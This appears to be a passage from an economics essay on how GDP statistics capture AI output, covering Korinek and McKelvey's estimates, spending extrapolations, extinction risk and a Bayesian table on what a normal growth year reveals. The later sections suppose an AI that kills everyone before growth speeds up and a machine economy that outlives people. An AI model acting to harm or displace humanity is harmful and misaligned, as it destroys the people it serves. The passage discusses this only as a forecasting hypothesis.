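Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more for the same money. The very large figures in the last row come from a further adjustment for better software. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on standard tests. The price of a fixed amount of its text fell by about 97% a year. Models' answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a useful answer fell by less, about 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI output as a year earlier. Spending on running the models also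 more than doubled each year, so output grew about 39-fold a year. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, a shorter account of the study, identifies better algorithms as the largest source of this growth, ahead of new data centres and better chips.

In Korinek's story of the two islands, "AI GDP" meant output as AI systems themselves would count it. Here it means the value that AI computing adds when companies sell its services, mostly to people, or use it to train new models. Electricity and human labour count as imports from the rest of the economy. This version doesn't measure what AI systems want, and it would need new prices if the human customers disappeared.

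By this measure, the AI sector passed the 30% threshold in 2024 with growth of 2,600%. That doesn't mean transformative AI had arrived, because the sector was still tiny. Nominal AI GDP rose by $148 billion from 2024 to 2025, about half a percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy. Valued at 2023 prices, however, AI output in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, roughly as much as everything the country produced, because old prices exaggerate the size of a sector whose product quickly becomes much cheaper.

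It is uncertain how much of the improvement in AI's quality is missing from official growth figures. Much of what AI companies sell is an intermediate good, used to make other products. Korinek and McKelvey estimate, as an upper bound, that real American GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all of the improvement had passed into final products. Adding 4 points to the recent average gives growth of about 6.4%, which would be extraordinary for the United States but far below 30%.

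The true figure is probably much lower than 2,600%. Conversable Economist points out that users may value faster and cleverer AI up to some level and care little about further improvement. Somebody who wants help with an email gains nothing from a model's ability to do advanced physics. Korinek and McKelvey accept that good test scores do not translate directly into economic value. They also had to guess how companies divide computing power between training and running models, and assumed an equal split. The data on spending and capacity are much more reliable than the 2,600% estimate.

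They are mainly concerned with what happens later, and do not claim that mismeasurement of AI distorts headline growth much today. Better computer chips made workers more productive, but the gains were limited by what people could do with them. AI that replaces workers would not have this limit. Buyers would then compare its price with a human wage instead of with the price of last year's model, and the price might stop falling. Growth in AI capacity could then show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly, after years in which falling prices had hidden it.

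A forecaster can also extrapolate the spending. If it kept growing at its 2025 rate of 142% a year, it would equal today's American GDP in five to six years. Either spending slows well before then, or AI becomes a very large part of the economy. Schubert considers similar extrapolations of AI companies' revenue the most direct evidence that AI will be a large share of the economy within a decade. One of his readers reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion after tripling in one quarter.

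Another reader, Yarrow Bouchard, objects that a trend is no guide to the future unless we know what causes it and whether the cause will last. Many young industries would have outgrown the rest of the world economy if their early growth had continued. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the assumption that growth will stay at 3% because it has for a long time. It will at least be clear by the early 2030s whether the extrapolated trend has broken, whereas the claim that output will *eventually* grow fast has no deadline.

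National accounts also leave out extinction risk. Import AI reports a May 2026 speech by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, who argued that a country which doubles both its GDP and its extinction risk has made a much worse bargain than its accounts suggest. Recessions end and countries rebuild after wars, he said, but after extinction "there is no rebound, no catch-up growth". That is true for people, but a machine economy could still rebound and catch up after they were gone. A statistic that recorded this recovery as growth would hide the loss that Leigh wants economists to count.

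### How much an ordinary year of growth reveals

A reader of Import AI remarked that GDP is a trailing indicator, which reveals a danger only after it has done harm. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much they should learn from a year of normal growth. The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

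Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, split equally between futures in which people see growth speed up and futures in which an AI kills everyone first and growth speeds up only afterwards. World output then grows by less than 10% in the next year. If growth is going to speed up while people are alive, it might have a 10% chance of reaching 10% that early. If an AI is going to kill everyone first, or if transformative AI won't arrive within five years, the chance is perhaps one in a thousand.

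| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of growth below 10% | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI within five years, and people see fast growth | 15% | 90% | 13.7% |
| AI within five years, and extinction comes before fast growth | 15% | 99.9% | 15.2% |
| No transformative AI within five years | 70% | 99.9% | 71.1% |

After a year of ordinary growth, the total probability of transformative AI within five years falls from 30% to about 29%, because such a year was likely under every hypothesis. By the same calculation, a year of 10% growth would raise it to about 96%.

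Someone who shares Christiano's view that AI will transform the economy gradually should learn more from an ordinary year. If the chance of an early boom in the first case were 50% instead of 10%, an ordinary year would lower the total from 30% to 24%. All of that fall would come from the first row, which would drop to 8%, while the probability that extinction comes before fast growth would rise from 15% to 16%.

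Growth figures cannot help the forecaster choose between the second and third hypotheses, no matter how many ordinary years follow. Growth looks the same under both until people die, so their relative odds stay at 15 to 70.
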